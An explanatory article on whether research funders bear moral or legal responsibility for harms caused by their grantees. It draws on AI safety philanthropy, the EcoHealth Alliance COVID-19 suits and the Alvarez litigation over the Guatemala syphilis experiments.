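# Moral and Legal Responsibility of Research Funders for Harms Caused by Grantees

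## Research funders, grantees and the kinds of responsibility

A research funder is a foundation, donor, agency or intermediary that gives money for research it does not itself carry out. The grantee is the person or organisation that receives the money and does the work. Research sometimes causes harm, as when a drug trial injures its volunteers or a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. Who is responsible if a foundation paid for research that caused a large-scale disaster, but nobody at the foundation did any of the research?

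The laboratory that caused the harm is the obvious party to hold responsible, but it may be able to pay for only a small part of the damage. It may also have done exactly what it promised in its grant application, and perhaps it could not have started without the grant. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have each worked on whether facts like these shift some of the responsibility to the funder, and they often mean different things by "responsibility".

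### From donor to laboratory

Research money usually passes through several parties. A donor endows a foundation, which makes a grant to a university or nonprofit, often on the advice of a separate organisation. The grantee may pass part of the grant on to someone else as a subgrant, which makes the grantee a funder too.

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, shows how many parties can be involved in a single grant. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the couple chose not to hire staff at their own foundation, Good Ventures. They worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell on a separate project, which became Coefficient. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the staff who investigate and recommend grants work at a company that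 makes no grants. The money comes from Good Ventures, a public charity, a social welfare organisation or donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a charity owns and a donor advises on. This arrangement puzzles grantees often enough that Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains why a grant may come from an entity with another name. A victim who wanted to sue "the funder" would have to decide whether that meant the people who judged the project, the entity that paid, or the couple whose money it was. The three are not wholly separate, because Tuna and Moskovitz also sit on the board of the advising company.

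Grantees can also lengthen the chain by passing money on. US universities passed on $10.5 billion of research money to other organisations in the 2024 fiscal year, $9.0 billion of it federal, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. In AI safety, BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation and received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) records that BlueDot had made 1,276 grants of its own by 1 November 2026. A small early grant can also precede a much larger one by several steps. Manifund is a platform that gives individuals budgets to grant as they see fit, and in August 2023 four of these people granted $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus. Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, the recipient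 of a $160 million grant from Coefficient, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

### Foundations, agencies and intermediaries

Private foundations answer to few people. Carl Schramm, who ran a large foundation at the time, wrote in *Law Outside the Market* (2006) that they have no shareholders or constituents, and repeated an older writer's remark that they enjoy "all assets and no liabilities". He meant this mostly as praise, since a foundation with nobody to please can back unpopular ideas. State attorneys general and the Internal Revenue Service check that American foundations pursue their charitable purposes and that their managers do not enrich themselves. Tax rules also require some checks on where the money goes, but regulators mostly leave good-faith decisions about grants alone. Because of this independence, no outsider routinely asks a foundation why it took a risk with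 other people's safety. If a court ever held a foundation liable, however, the foundation would have an endowment from which to pay damages.

Public agencies spend far more on research than foundations do. American universities spent $117.7 billion on research in the 2024 fiscal year, of which the federal government paid for 55% and nonprofit organisations 5.7%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The health department, which includes the National Institutes of Health, provided $35.5 billion. Agencies answer to elected officials, and their spending is more fully documented, because recipients of most federal money must report each first-tier subaward of $30,000 or more, a rule set out in ProcurementExpress' *Finding 568228 (2024-001)*, an audit record. Agencies are less exposed to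 lawsuits than foundations are, because a victim can sue the US government for a tort only where Congress has consented.

Intermediaries distribute other people's money and keep little of it. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, has about one full-time staff member, and Manifund expects it to give away $40 million in 2026. An organisation like that may know a project better than the donors do, but after a disaster it would probably be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed.

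### Causing, blame, repair and liability

In the 1960s the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish the meanings of "responsible". The captain was responsible for the passengers' safety because that was his job. He claimed that storms were responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors thought him sane, and so responsible for what he did, and the courts held him responsible for the deaths. As *Hart on Responsibility* sets out, Hart called these, in order, role-responsibility, causal responsibility, capacity-responsibility and liability-responsibility. Disputes about funders involve four slightly different questions: whether the funder helped cause the harm, whether it deserves blame, whether it has a duty to repair the damage, and whether a court would make it pay.

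Someone who causes harm is not necessarily to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may be blameless. A foundation could be in the same position if it funded a routine study of soil bacteria that produced something lethal no expert had foreseen.

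Someone can also be blameworthy when no harm occurs. If a foundation's staff approve a reckless experiment after two reviewers have warned them against it, and the experiment fails without injuring anyone, the staff have chosen badly but have no harm to repair. If the laboratory had done wrong with their help, philosophers would have asked about complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else.

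A duty to repair is an obligation to make good a loss, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) illustrates the intuition with the example of someone who makes a mess on a neighbour's land and should clean it up, however hard they tried to avoid making it. The duty can even fall on someone who did not cause the loss. A funder that promises to compensate injured volunteers in a drug trial owes them the money when a nurse's mistake causes the injury.

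Legal liability is distinct from all three. A victim may have a sound moral claim but no legal one, because the time limit for suing has passed or because the law never recognised a duty towards that victim. Conversely, a person who is incapable of reasonable care can be liable in tort for failing to take it, even if they are not to blame for the incapacity. A victim who wins in court may also go uncompensated because the defendant cannot pay.

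In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2008) argued that Hart and the American philosopher Joel Feinberg had both overrated the kind of responsibility that ends in blame or punishment. For Gardner, the basic kind is the ability to give a justification or an excuse for what one did. On this view, it is fair to ask a foundation after a disaster why it paid for the work, even if it has a good answer.

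### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law is the part of the law under which a victim sues the person who injured them, usually for money. Most accidents fall under negligence. To win, the victim has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the victim, or a class of people that includes the victim, reasonable care.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
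- **Causation:** the breach led to the harm, and the link between them was close enough for the law to count it.
- **Damage:** the victim suffered a loss that the law recognises.

A negligence claim fails if duty, breach, causation or damage is missing. All four are easy to show against a laboratory that skips a safety check and infects a neighbour, but two steps further back, at a foundation, only the damage is as clear. The foundation may owe no duty to the victim, who is a stranger to it, and it is hard to say how much care a reasonable funder takes over work it does not run. The foundation can also argue that it did not cause the harm because the laboratory would have found the money elsewhere. The suits against EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that passed US federal money to a laboratory in Wuhan, tested whether funding research is enough to create a duty.

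Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by contrasting driving with blasting. Drivers have a duty not to injure people by driving negligently, so a driver who took every reasonable precaution and still hit someone has a defence. Blasters have a duty not to injure people by blasting, whether or not they are negligent. A blaster who injures a neighbour must pay damages even after taking perfect precautions and having good reason to blast. Courts reserve this rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Some research might qualify, but a plaintiff suing a funder would still have to persuade a court that funding a dangerous activity counts as carrying it out.

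The choice between negligence and strict liability has always involved more than fairness to victims. Some scholars think negligence law developed partly to protect young industries from the heavier burden of strict liability, according to *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*. A similar argument applies to research, since a funder that had to pay for every accident might stop funding useful but risky work. This account applies to common-law countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia. Continental European legal systems rely on detailed civil codes, and some, particularly France's, treat the same situations quite differently.

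### The example grant

An invented case, called the example grant from here on, illustrates these ideas. A foundation with $500 million in assets gives $2 million to a research project with a total budget of $10 million. The project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. If the foundation had refused, other donors would probably have filled the gap.

The probability and the size of the harm are made up, but the grant is an ordinary one. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance gives a typical range of $200,000 to $2 million a year. This kind of funder is also used to thinking about small chances of very large outcomes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the organisation took up AI safety early because a low probability of a very big outcome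 justified the attention. A funder that reasons this way about the possible benefits of its grants has little excuse for ignoring a small chance that one of them does great harm.

### Who funds AI safety

A philanthropic AI funder is a foundation or donor fund that pays for work meant to make AI safer or better governed. Manifund keeps a list of them that includes Manifund itself. The amounts below are as of 1 November 2026 and cover AI safety only. Many are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another.

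| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser and funder, financed mainly by Tuna and Moskovitz | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100m |
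| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant process for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes grants | almost nothing | $11m |
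| GTR AI Safety Fund | Grant programme of a Berlin foundation | no figure | about $10m |
| Manifund | Open platform for grants and regranting | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m |

Older foundations also fund work on AI risk, but on a smaller scale. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, totaling $450,000, for a series of meetings on AI risk between leading scientists.

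Funding for AI safety is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025 adds up two of Coefficient's public grant lists.) Coefficient also makes decisions faster now, and a typical grant needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. Much more money may come from the co-founders and employees of Anthropic, the AI company that went public in November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Nobody knows yet how much of that will go to AI safety,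 and many employees who might also give cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

### Why the evidence comes from medicine and biology

Philanthropy for AI safety is too young to have much of a record of harm, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026. Medical philanthropy has a century of experience. Schramm recounts that the Rockefeller Foundation was fighting hookworm and developing a yellow fever vaccine in the first decades of the twentieth century. Medical research also involves much more money. American universities spent $66.8 billion on the life sciences in the 2024 fiscal year and $4.0 billion on computing. Nonprofits supplied $4.1 billion of the life sciences spending and $110 million of the computing spending, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures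 at institutions in the standard form survey population*. Those figures leave out independent research groups, where much AI safety work happens.

Medical harm is also easier to take to court, because an injured trial volunteer is identifiable, has a diagnosed injury and signed a consent form. Pathogen research is closer to the example grant, because the chance of disaster is small and the victims would be strangers who never agreed to the risk. The legal question of whether a funder owes strangers a duty of care carries over to AI fairly well, since it depends more on the relationship between the parties than on the science. Estimates of the chance of a pathogen accident can't be applied to AI, because a laboratory leak and the misuse of a published AI method happen in quite different ways.

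## Court rulings on funding alone: the EcoHealth Alliance cases

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied diseases that pass from animals to people, was both a grantee and a funder. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave it a five-year award for research on bat coronaviruses. According to *Matter of McKinniss v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024), a decision of the New York Supreme Court, Rockland County, each year's budget included money for a subcontract with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, and the NIH approved it. The institute's share in 2019 was allegedly a little over $76,000. People who had fallen seriously ill with COVID-19, and relatives of people who had died of it, later sued EcoHealth, alleging that the virus had escaped from the Wuhan laboratory.

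Judges in New York have dismissed four of these suits, all before hearing any evidence. Seven estates and one survivor filed the earliest, *McKinniss*, in October 2022, bringing thirteen claims, from negligence to assault and battery, against EcoHealth and several scientists. The Rockland County judge dismissed them all in September 2023 and refused to reopen the case in February 2024. Two more estates and a man who had caught the disease several times lost *Vega v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2023) in the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, in December 2023. (The state's Supreme Court is a trial court, and its highest court is the Court of Appeals.)

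Susan Heath, a Colorado widow whose husband died in October 2021, sued in federal court instead. District Judge Jennifer Rochon dismissed the suit (*Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance*, 2024), and three Second Circuit judges upheld the dismissal (*Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance*, 2025). The US Supreme Court declined to hear Heath's appeal on 23 February 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

The plaintiffs in the remaining case, *Golden*, lost in a Manhattan trial court in February 2024 and again in the Appellate Division, First Department (*Golden v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, 2025). The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal in May 2026 (*Jenny Golden, etc. v EcoHealth Alliance Inc*, 2026). The *McKinniss* plaintiffs also appealed, but no ruling on their appeal appears to have been published.

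### The leak as an assumption

None of these courts decided where the virus came from. When a defendant moves to dismiss a suit, judges assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether the plaintiff would still lose. Rochon therefore assumed that the virus leaked from the Wuhan laboratory in September 2019 and asked whether EcoHealth would then be liable. Rochon did not need to consider EcoHealth's argument that Heath's account of the origin was implausible, because the negligence claim failed on another ground.

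The trial judge in *Golden* took "judicial notice" that governments and scientists disagree about the virus's origin, which means the judge accepted the disagreement as a fact beyond reasonable dispute, without requiring proof. The Appellate Division, First Department declined to do even that because it found the issue too complex to understand without expert help. Earlier in the same appeal, the plaintiffs had asked the court to take notice of a House of Representatives subcommittee's final report on the pandemic, and the court refused in *Matter of SARS-CoV-2 v Eco Health Alliance Inc* (2025). The judge in *Vega* wrote more loosely that the virus "is believed" to have escaped from Wuhan, but heard no evidence on the question.

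### Why EcoHealth owed no duty of care

The negligence claims all failed on the first element, duty. New York judges decide whether a duty of care exists as a question of law, so a case can end on that question before anyone testifies. The defendant must owe the duty to the injured person. In *Golden*, the judges accepted that the plaintiffs had alleged a general duty to society, but held that the claim required a specific duty to the plaintiffs themselves.

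New York law seldom requires one party to control what another does. In the leading case, *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers, arguing that they could have marketed and distributed their guns more carefully. The Court of Appeals held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty because the potential plaintiffs were too numerous and the link between a manufacturer and an eventual victim was too remote.

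*Hamilton* left two exceptions. A defendant may owe a duty if it has actual control over the person who does the harm, as an employer has over an employee. It may also owe one if its relationship with the victim requires it to protect them, as a railway must protect its passengers. In both situations, the defendant must be the party best placed to prevent the harm, and the relationship limits the number of people who can sue.

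Heath alleged in her complaint that EcoHealth gave money to the Wuhan institute over which it "had no supervision nor control", and that it had no way of knowing how safe the laboratories were. She meant this as an accusation of carelessness, but the Second Circuit held that it ruled out any plausible inference that EcoHealth had actual control or was best placed to protect her husband. In the district court opinion, Rochon also wrote that Heath had not alleged that EcoHealth had any power, contractual or otherwise, to dictate or even suggest what the institute did with the money.

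The plaintiffs also had no relationship with EcoHealth. The *McKinniss* judge pointed out that they had never dealt with it and were no different from anyone else in the world who caught the virus. In *Vega* the judge found that EcoHealth had the same connection with the plaintiffs as "with every other person on Earth".

On appeal, Heath argued that a leak was foreseeable and that this was enough to create a duty. The judges doubted that her husband's death was a foreseeable result of what EcoHealth did, but held that foreseeability could not create a duty by itself anyway. Under *Hamilton*, it determines only how far a duty extends once a court has found one. On this reasoning, a foundation that read a safety report predicting a particular accident and still funded the laboratory would owe the victims of that accident no duty in negligence, provided it had no control over the laboratory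 and no special relationship with the victims.

Heath tried to avoid the *Hamilton* precedent by citing *Baker v. Saint-Gobain* (2017), in which manufacturers had released the chemical PFOA into groundwater. The federal judge in that case found that they had a duty not to pollute the drinking water of people nearby. Rochon rejected the comparison because those companies had discharged the chemical themselves and controlled how they disposed of it. EcoHealth had only paid someone else, and Heath had not alleged that EcoHealth's money went to the dangerous experiments.

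Judges in New York also weigh policy when they decide whether to recognise a duty. They consider what people reasonably expect of one another, how many claims would follow, and whether the defendant would in effect become an insurer for everyone affected. The *McKinniss* judge put the number of potential plaintiffs at more than 770 million. The *Vega* judge thought that American claims alone, including those from bereaved families, could reach the hundreds of millions.

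The *Vega* plaintiffs answered that the time limit for suing was about to expire and that hardly anyone else had come forward. The judge replied that people were still catching the disease and that the time limit might restart with each new infection or strain, so EcoHealth's liability could begin again every time the virus changed. The judge considered this reason enough, on its own, to dismiss the complaint.

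### Whether funding is abnormally dangerous

The plaintiffs also claimed strict liability, which would have spared them from proving that EcoHealth was careless. New York courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous with a six-factor test from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law. No single factor is decisive. Rochon applied them in *Heath* as follows:

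| Factor | Finding on EcoHealth's funding |
|---|---|
| The activity carries a high degree of risk of some harm | Heath gave no facts to show that funding does |
| The resulting harm is likely to be great | Heath did not explain why funding research would make a leak likely |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Heath's negligence claim implied that care would reduce or eliminate it |
| The activity is not in common use | Nothing showed that funding medical research is uncommon |
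| The activity is inappropriate to the place | Nothing showed that funding such research is inappropriate |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Nothing showed that it does, and the NIH had provided the money |

These findings all concern the payment. Heath had argued that the danger came from "gain-of-function" research, experiments expected to make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. But she had not alleged that EcoHealth carried out such experiments or that its money paid for them.

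The *Golden* plaintiffs alleged more, claiming that EcoHealth had taken part in modifying dangerous coronaviruses, but they also lost. The First Department judges found that the only connection they alleged between EcoHealth and the Wuhan laboratory was the funding of gain-of-function research there. The judges considered the danger of the virus irrelevant because they had to decide whether each defendant's own conduct was abnormally dangerous. They could not see how "mere funding" created a high risk that reasonable care could not remove. EcoHealth did not control the laboratory or its methods, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that it could.

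This follows from the purpose of strict liability, which falls on whoever carries on the dangerous activity. A bank that lends to a demolition company does not set off explosives. If judges treated paying for an experiment as doing it, they would need some way to spare the laboratory's landlord and equipment suppliers, who also make its work possible. But the danger of a payment depends on what it buys. A judge who asks whether funding in general is dangerous will nearly always say no, even if the grant paid for one experiment that could start a pandemic.

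A plaintiff who cannot show that the funder controlled the laboratory is therefore likely to lose a strict liability claim for much the same reason as a negligence claim.

The third factor also makes it difficult for victims to argue both negligence and strict liability. To win in negligence, they have to show that proper care would have prevented the leak, but their strict liability claim is stronger if they show that no amount of care could have. The judges in *McKinniss*, *Vega* and *Heath* all used the plaintiffs' complaints about poor safety against their strict liability claims.

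In the example grant, a court that looked at the experiment would find that a disaster was unlikely but would be enormous if it happened, so the first two factors might support different conclusions. A court that followed *Golden* would instead look at the foundation's $2 million payment and would very probably dismiss the claim.

### Nuisance and the "special injury" rule

Some of the plaintiffs relied on a third legal theory, public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the health or safety of a considerable number of people. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if they suffered a special injury, one different in kind from the general public's. People with physical injuries can usually meet this requirement. In *Johnson v. Bryco Arms* (2004), for example, a federal judge in New York found that a man shot during an attempted robbery had a special injury and so could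 sue companies that had made and sold the gun.

The *Golden* judges accepted that physical injuries are generally enough, but made an exception for a new virus. They reasoned that the nuisance was the creation and release of the virus, and that everyone infected suffered the same kind of injury, with fatal and mild infections differing only in degree.

The *Vega* judge was less sure whether one infection could differ in kind from another. That claim also failed because nobody could tell how much, if at all, EcoHealth had contributed to the plaintiffs' injuries. The rule weakens a private victim's claim when everyone else is a victim too, but it would not stop a state attorney general from suing a funder, because public officials do not have to show a special injury.

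### Supervision and legal risk

If control creates a duty, a funder might reduce its legal risk by supervising less. Suppose two foundations each make the example grant. One sends the money and asks for a report at the end of the year. The other inspects the laboratory, approves each risky experiment in advance and can order the work to stop. The second foundation would be more likely to prevent a disaster, but if one happened, victims would have a much better case against it than against the first, because it had the kind of control that Heath could not allege.

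The strength of this incentive depends on how much supervision counts as actual control, which the EcoHealth cases do not settle. The judges ruled that a funder without control owes no duty, which leaves open whether a funder with some control owes one. *Hamilton* refers to actual control of the other party's actions, and a foundation that reads progress reports or pays for a safety audit probably falls well short of that.

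Duty is also only the first of the four elements of negligence. A foundation that owed a duty could still win if it had inspected the laboratory conscientiously, because the inspection would be good evidence that it took reasonable care.

A foundation may be in the worst position if it has power over a grantee's work but does not use it. Rochon asked whether EcoHealth had the "authority or ability" to direct the work, and a contract can give a funder authority that it never exercises. If a foundation reserves the right to stop an experiment but never visits the laboratory, victims can argue that it had control and was careless. Its lawyers might advise it to give up the right, but it would do better to use it.

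Funders also have reasons outside tort law to supervise their grantees. The US government suspended and later debarred EcoHealth, partly over its monitoring of the Wuhan laboratory, even as judges were finding that it owed the pandemic's victims nothing. A private foundation that takes no federal money has less to fear from debarment, so it may have a stronger incentive to avoid supervising grantees.

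Plaintiffs' lawyers can also learn from *Heath*. Patricia Finn, who represented both Heath and the *Golden* plaintiffs, stressed how little EcoHealth knew about the laboratory. This argument made EcoHealth look reckless but defeated Heath's negligence claim. A lawyer bringing a similar case today would look for every sign of control in the subcontract, such as reporting requirements or a right to withhold payment. No court in these cases had to decide whether such terms would amount to actual control.

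### The size of the disaster

The courts' fear of unlimited liability also has the awkward consequence that a funder may be less likely to owe a duty if its grantee harms more people. If a leak infected a dozen people living next to a laboratory, a judge could list the possible plaintiffs and estimate their losses. A judge could not do this after a pandemic, and in *Vega* such open-ended liability was reason enough to dismiss the suit.

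Rochon cited a ruling from the litigation over the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which the judge had considered whether the claimants were a known and limited group, so the number of victims is not quite the whole test. It can be possible to list everyone killed by an explosion, even if there are thousands of them, but not everyone harmed by an infection that passes between strangers for years. A small number of victims would not by itself establish a duty either, because the dozen neighbours would still have to show that the funder controlled the laboratory or had a special relationship with them.

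There is a reasonable case for the courts' caution. In the example grant, the harm is $1 trillion and the foundation has $500 million. If it paid out everything it had, 99.95% of the loss would remain, and its other grantees would lose their funding. But a ruling of no duty would also excuse the foundation from paying the $500 million. Tort law would then put no more pressure on it over a project that might kill millions of people than over one that might injure a single technician, and perhaps less.

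### The chilling of research

The judges also worried that liability would discourage useful science. The *McKinniss* judge warned of "the chilling of scientific research" needed to prevent or cure future pandemics. The *Vega* judge reasoned that the chance of having a vaccine before the next pandemic was worth the risks of studying bat viruses. The judge added that if the plaintiffs were right, every scientist in the world would owe them a duty.

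Many defence lawyers would probably agree. Eric Alexander, who writes about drug and medical device litigation from the defence side, welcomed Rochon's decision in January 2025 and thought that holding EcoHealth liable would have been unprecedented. He connected the case to *Palsgraf* (1928), a New York case about how far legal responsibility for the consequences of a careless act extends. He quoted the dissenting judge, who wrote that the law stops tracing causes at some point because of "practical politics", not logic. This reasoning supports the result in *Heath*, but it also means that courts or legislators could draw the line elsewhere.

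Neither Rochon nor the *Vega* judge cited a study of how funders or scientists respond to the threat of liability. Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?* that little is known about the incentives liability creates in this field, or whether they change anyone's behaviour. This lack of evidence equally weakens the courts' argument that suits would deter research and the argument that suits would make research safer.

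### The case for keeping strict liability available

The main response to the rulings came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which was not trying to win the case for the plaintiffs. LASST takes no formal position on the origin of COVID-19, though it considers a laboratory origin credible. It was concerned about the wording of the *McKinniss* decision, in which the judge wrote that "laboratory accidents are rare", that a laboratory is an appropriate place for research, and that scientific research does not carry a high degree of risk. LASST feared that later courts would read this to mean that strict liability could never apply to research, however dangerous.

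LASST drafted an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party, which the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the molecular biologist Alina Chan and the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos joined. They argued that laboratory accidents are more common than the judge assumed and that new technology is making them more likely. They also argued that for some research on potential pandemic pathogens, the dangers almost certainly outweigh the benefits. LASST holds that courts should treat such research as abnormally dangerous if a laboratory does it at a biosafety level too low for the pathogen.

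LASST also cites an estimate by Geetha Jeyapragasan of MIT that bears on the sixth factor, value to the community. Jeyapragasan compared the benefits of identifying a virus that could cause a pandemic with the risks of accident and deliberate misuse, and concluded that the expected value was strongly negative. The *Vega* judge had reached the opposite conclusion about very similar research without making such a calculation.

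LASST was particularly concerned about privately funded research. The federal oversight policy of May 2024 applied only to research that federal agencies funded or sponsored. The Federal Select Agent Program does bind private laboratories, but it covers only a list of dangerous agents that officials update every two years. A private donor could therefore pay a laboratory to modify an unlisted virus, and neither set of rules would apply. LASST regarded tort law as the only legal check on work of this kind.

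The courts gave this argument little attention. In *McKinniss v Ecohealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), a state appeals court, the Appellate Division, Second Department, refused to accept the brief. In *Heath*, the Second Circuit listed LASST, Lipsitch and Lentzos as amici, but not Chan, and did not discuss their arguments. It then described biomedical research as common, valuable and capable of being made safe with reasonable care, the sort of general statement LASST had hoped to prevent.

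The politics of the litigation may not have helped. LASST, which supports vaccination, wrote that anti-vaccine sentiment seemed to be driving some of the suits. America's Frontline Doctors, known for opposing COVID-19 vaccines, was among the groups that later supported Heath's petition to the Supreme Court (*Certificate of Service*, 2026).

Even if the judges had accepted LASST's proposal, it would have helped victims sue laboratories more than funders, because it would make whoever conducts dangerous research strictly liable. A judge could accept everything in the brief about accidents and still dismiss a claim against a foundation, because under *Golden* a foundation's liability depends only on what it did itself. Funders might be affected indirectly, since a laboratory facing strict liability would want insurance and would probably ask its funders to pay for it.

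### How far the rulings reach

All four cases applied New York law, and most of the decisions bind few other courts. The trial judges' rulings in *McKinniss* and *Vega* bind no other court. The appeal ruling in *Golden* carries the most weight because trial courts in Manhattan and the Bronx must follow it, and trial courts elsewhere in the state generally do too unless their own appeal court has ruled differently. The Second Department, the appeal court that covers Rockland and Nassau counties, is free to disagree with it.

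The Second Circuit decided *Heath* by summary order, a short ruling that lawyers may cite but that sets no precedent. The judges refused Heath's request to refer the question, a matter of state law, to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. That court declined to hear *Golden* without giving reasons on the merits, so it has never decided whether a research funder can owe a duty to people whom its grantee harms. The US Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Heath* does not settle the question either, because the court turns down most petitions without considering whether the decision below was right.

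Courts in other states and countries may find the New York reasoning persuasive, but they are free to reject it. The reasoning is also limited to what the plaintiffs alleged, which the judges took to be only funding. A funder that had designed the experiment or directed the staff would have found it much harder to get the claims dismissed.

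## Suits over funders who knew, directed or took part

In the EcoHealth cases, the judges found no link between the funder and the harm except money. Other plaintiffs have alleged closer links. In one case a foundation's officer ran the organisation that carried out the research, and in another the funder had read a detailed description of what a doctor planned to do to his patients. These suits lasted longer, and one ended in a payment to the victims.

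### The Guatemala experiments

In the 1940s the US government wanted better ways to protect its soldiers from syphilis and gonorrhoea. Juan Funes, a Guatemalan doctor, proposed testing preventive treatments on prison inmates in Guatemala, who would volunteer to have sex with infected sex workers. US Surgeon General Thomas Parran approved the plan in 1946, and the government granted $110,450 to the Pan-American Sanitary Bureau, an intergovernmental health body. John Cutler, a junior officer of the US Public Health Service, led the research team.

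The Fourth Circuit, which later heard the victims' case, described what happened next in *In re Estate of Alvarez v. Rockefeller Foundation* (2024). Sex with infected partners seldom gave the prisoners syphilis, so the researchers injected them with it. They then infected soldiers, sex workers and patients in a psychiatric hospital, some of whom objected. No record shows that any of these people consented. Between May 1947 and October 1948, the team ran 50 experiments on 1,308 people aged 10 to 72. Of the 219 prisoners they exposed to syphilis, only 92 received any treatment.

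The US government hid the experiments for more than sixty years, until a historian published an analysis of archived papers in 2010. Victims and their families sued federal officials the next year. A judge dismissed the suit in 2012 because the government, which had funded the experiments, had not consented to be sued. The judge also found that the successor to the grantee, the Sanitary Bureau, was immune.

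In 2015 they sued three private organisations instead, for $1 billion. Johns Hopkins University employed many members of the committee that had recommended the grant, and Bristol-Myers Squibb's predecessors had made the penicillin. The third defendant, the Rockefeller Foundation, had links to two of the officials involved. Parran sat on its board while he was Surgeon General, and Frederick Soper, one of its associate directors, became head of the Sanitary Bureau in February 1947. The grant papers named Soper as the "Investigator", and his journal described the deliberate infections. The foundation paid his salary until January 1948, but the government funded the experiments.

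The plaintiffs sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring some claims in US federal courts over violations of international law. In 2017 the trial judge dismissed their claims under Guatemalan law and most of their claims that the defendants had carried out the experiments themselves. He let the plaintiffs pursue claims of conspiracy and of aiding and abetting, which means substantially helping someone else commit a wrong. To win on aiding and abetting, they would have to prove that a defendant had helped with the purpose of making the crime easier, and not just that it had known about the crime.

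Unlike the EcoHealth plaintiffs, the Alvarez plaintiffs could now demand documents and question witnesses. The defendants appealed on whether US corporations could be liable under the statute. The parties dropped that appeal in June 2021, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Estate of Arturo Giron Alvarez, et al. v. The Johns Hopkins University*. In 2022 the trial judge rejected a further defence, that the harm had happened abroad. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Holds that ATS Claims for Medical Experimentation Are Not Impermissibly Extraterritorial* (2022) explains that he found Americans had conceived, designed and approved the experiments in the United States. But he ruled for the defendants because Parran and Soper had not been acting for them.

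### Why paying Soper's salary was not enough

A foundation can act only through people, so to hold Rockefeller liable for what Soper did, the plaintiffs had to show that he was its agent, meaning that he acted on its behalf and under its control. When an employer lends a worker to someone else, the borrower is liable for what the worker does in the new job. Judges decide whether the employer or the borrower is responsible by asking whose work the person was doing and who had the power to direct it. Who paid the person's wages is evidence but does not settle the question.

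The plaintiffs appealed only over Soper, and the Fourth Circuit ruled against them. The foundation had paid his salary because the Sanitary Bureau was short of money, and the bureau took over the payments once it could afford to. The bureau's constitution barred staff from taking instructions from any outside authority. Soper wrote that he was no longer with the foundation, although he was still formally one of its officers. The plaintiffs pointed out that the foundation had long wanted a cure for syphilis, but the judges thought this shared aim was far too weak a connection to make Soper the foundation's agent.

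The plaintiffs also argued that the foundation could have controlled Soper even if it chose not to. The judges found no evidence that it could have, so they did not have to decide whether an unused power would have been enough. At the hearing, the plaintiffs stressed that Soper had to send the foundation monthly reports. This might have been their best evidence, but they had not properly presented it to the trial judge, and the appeal judges refused to consider it.

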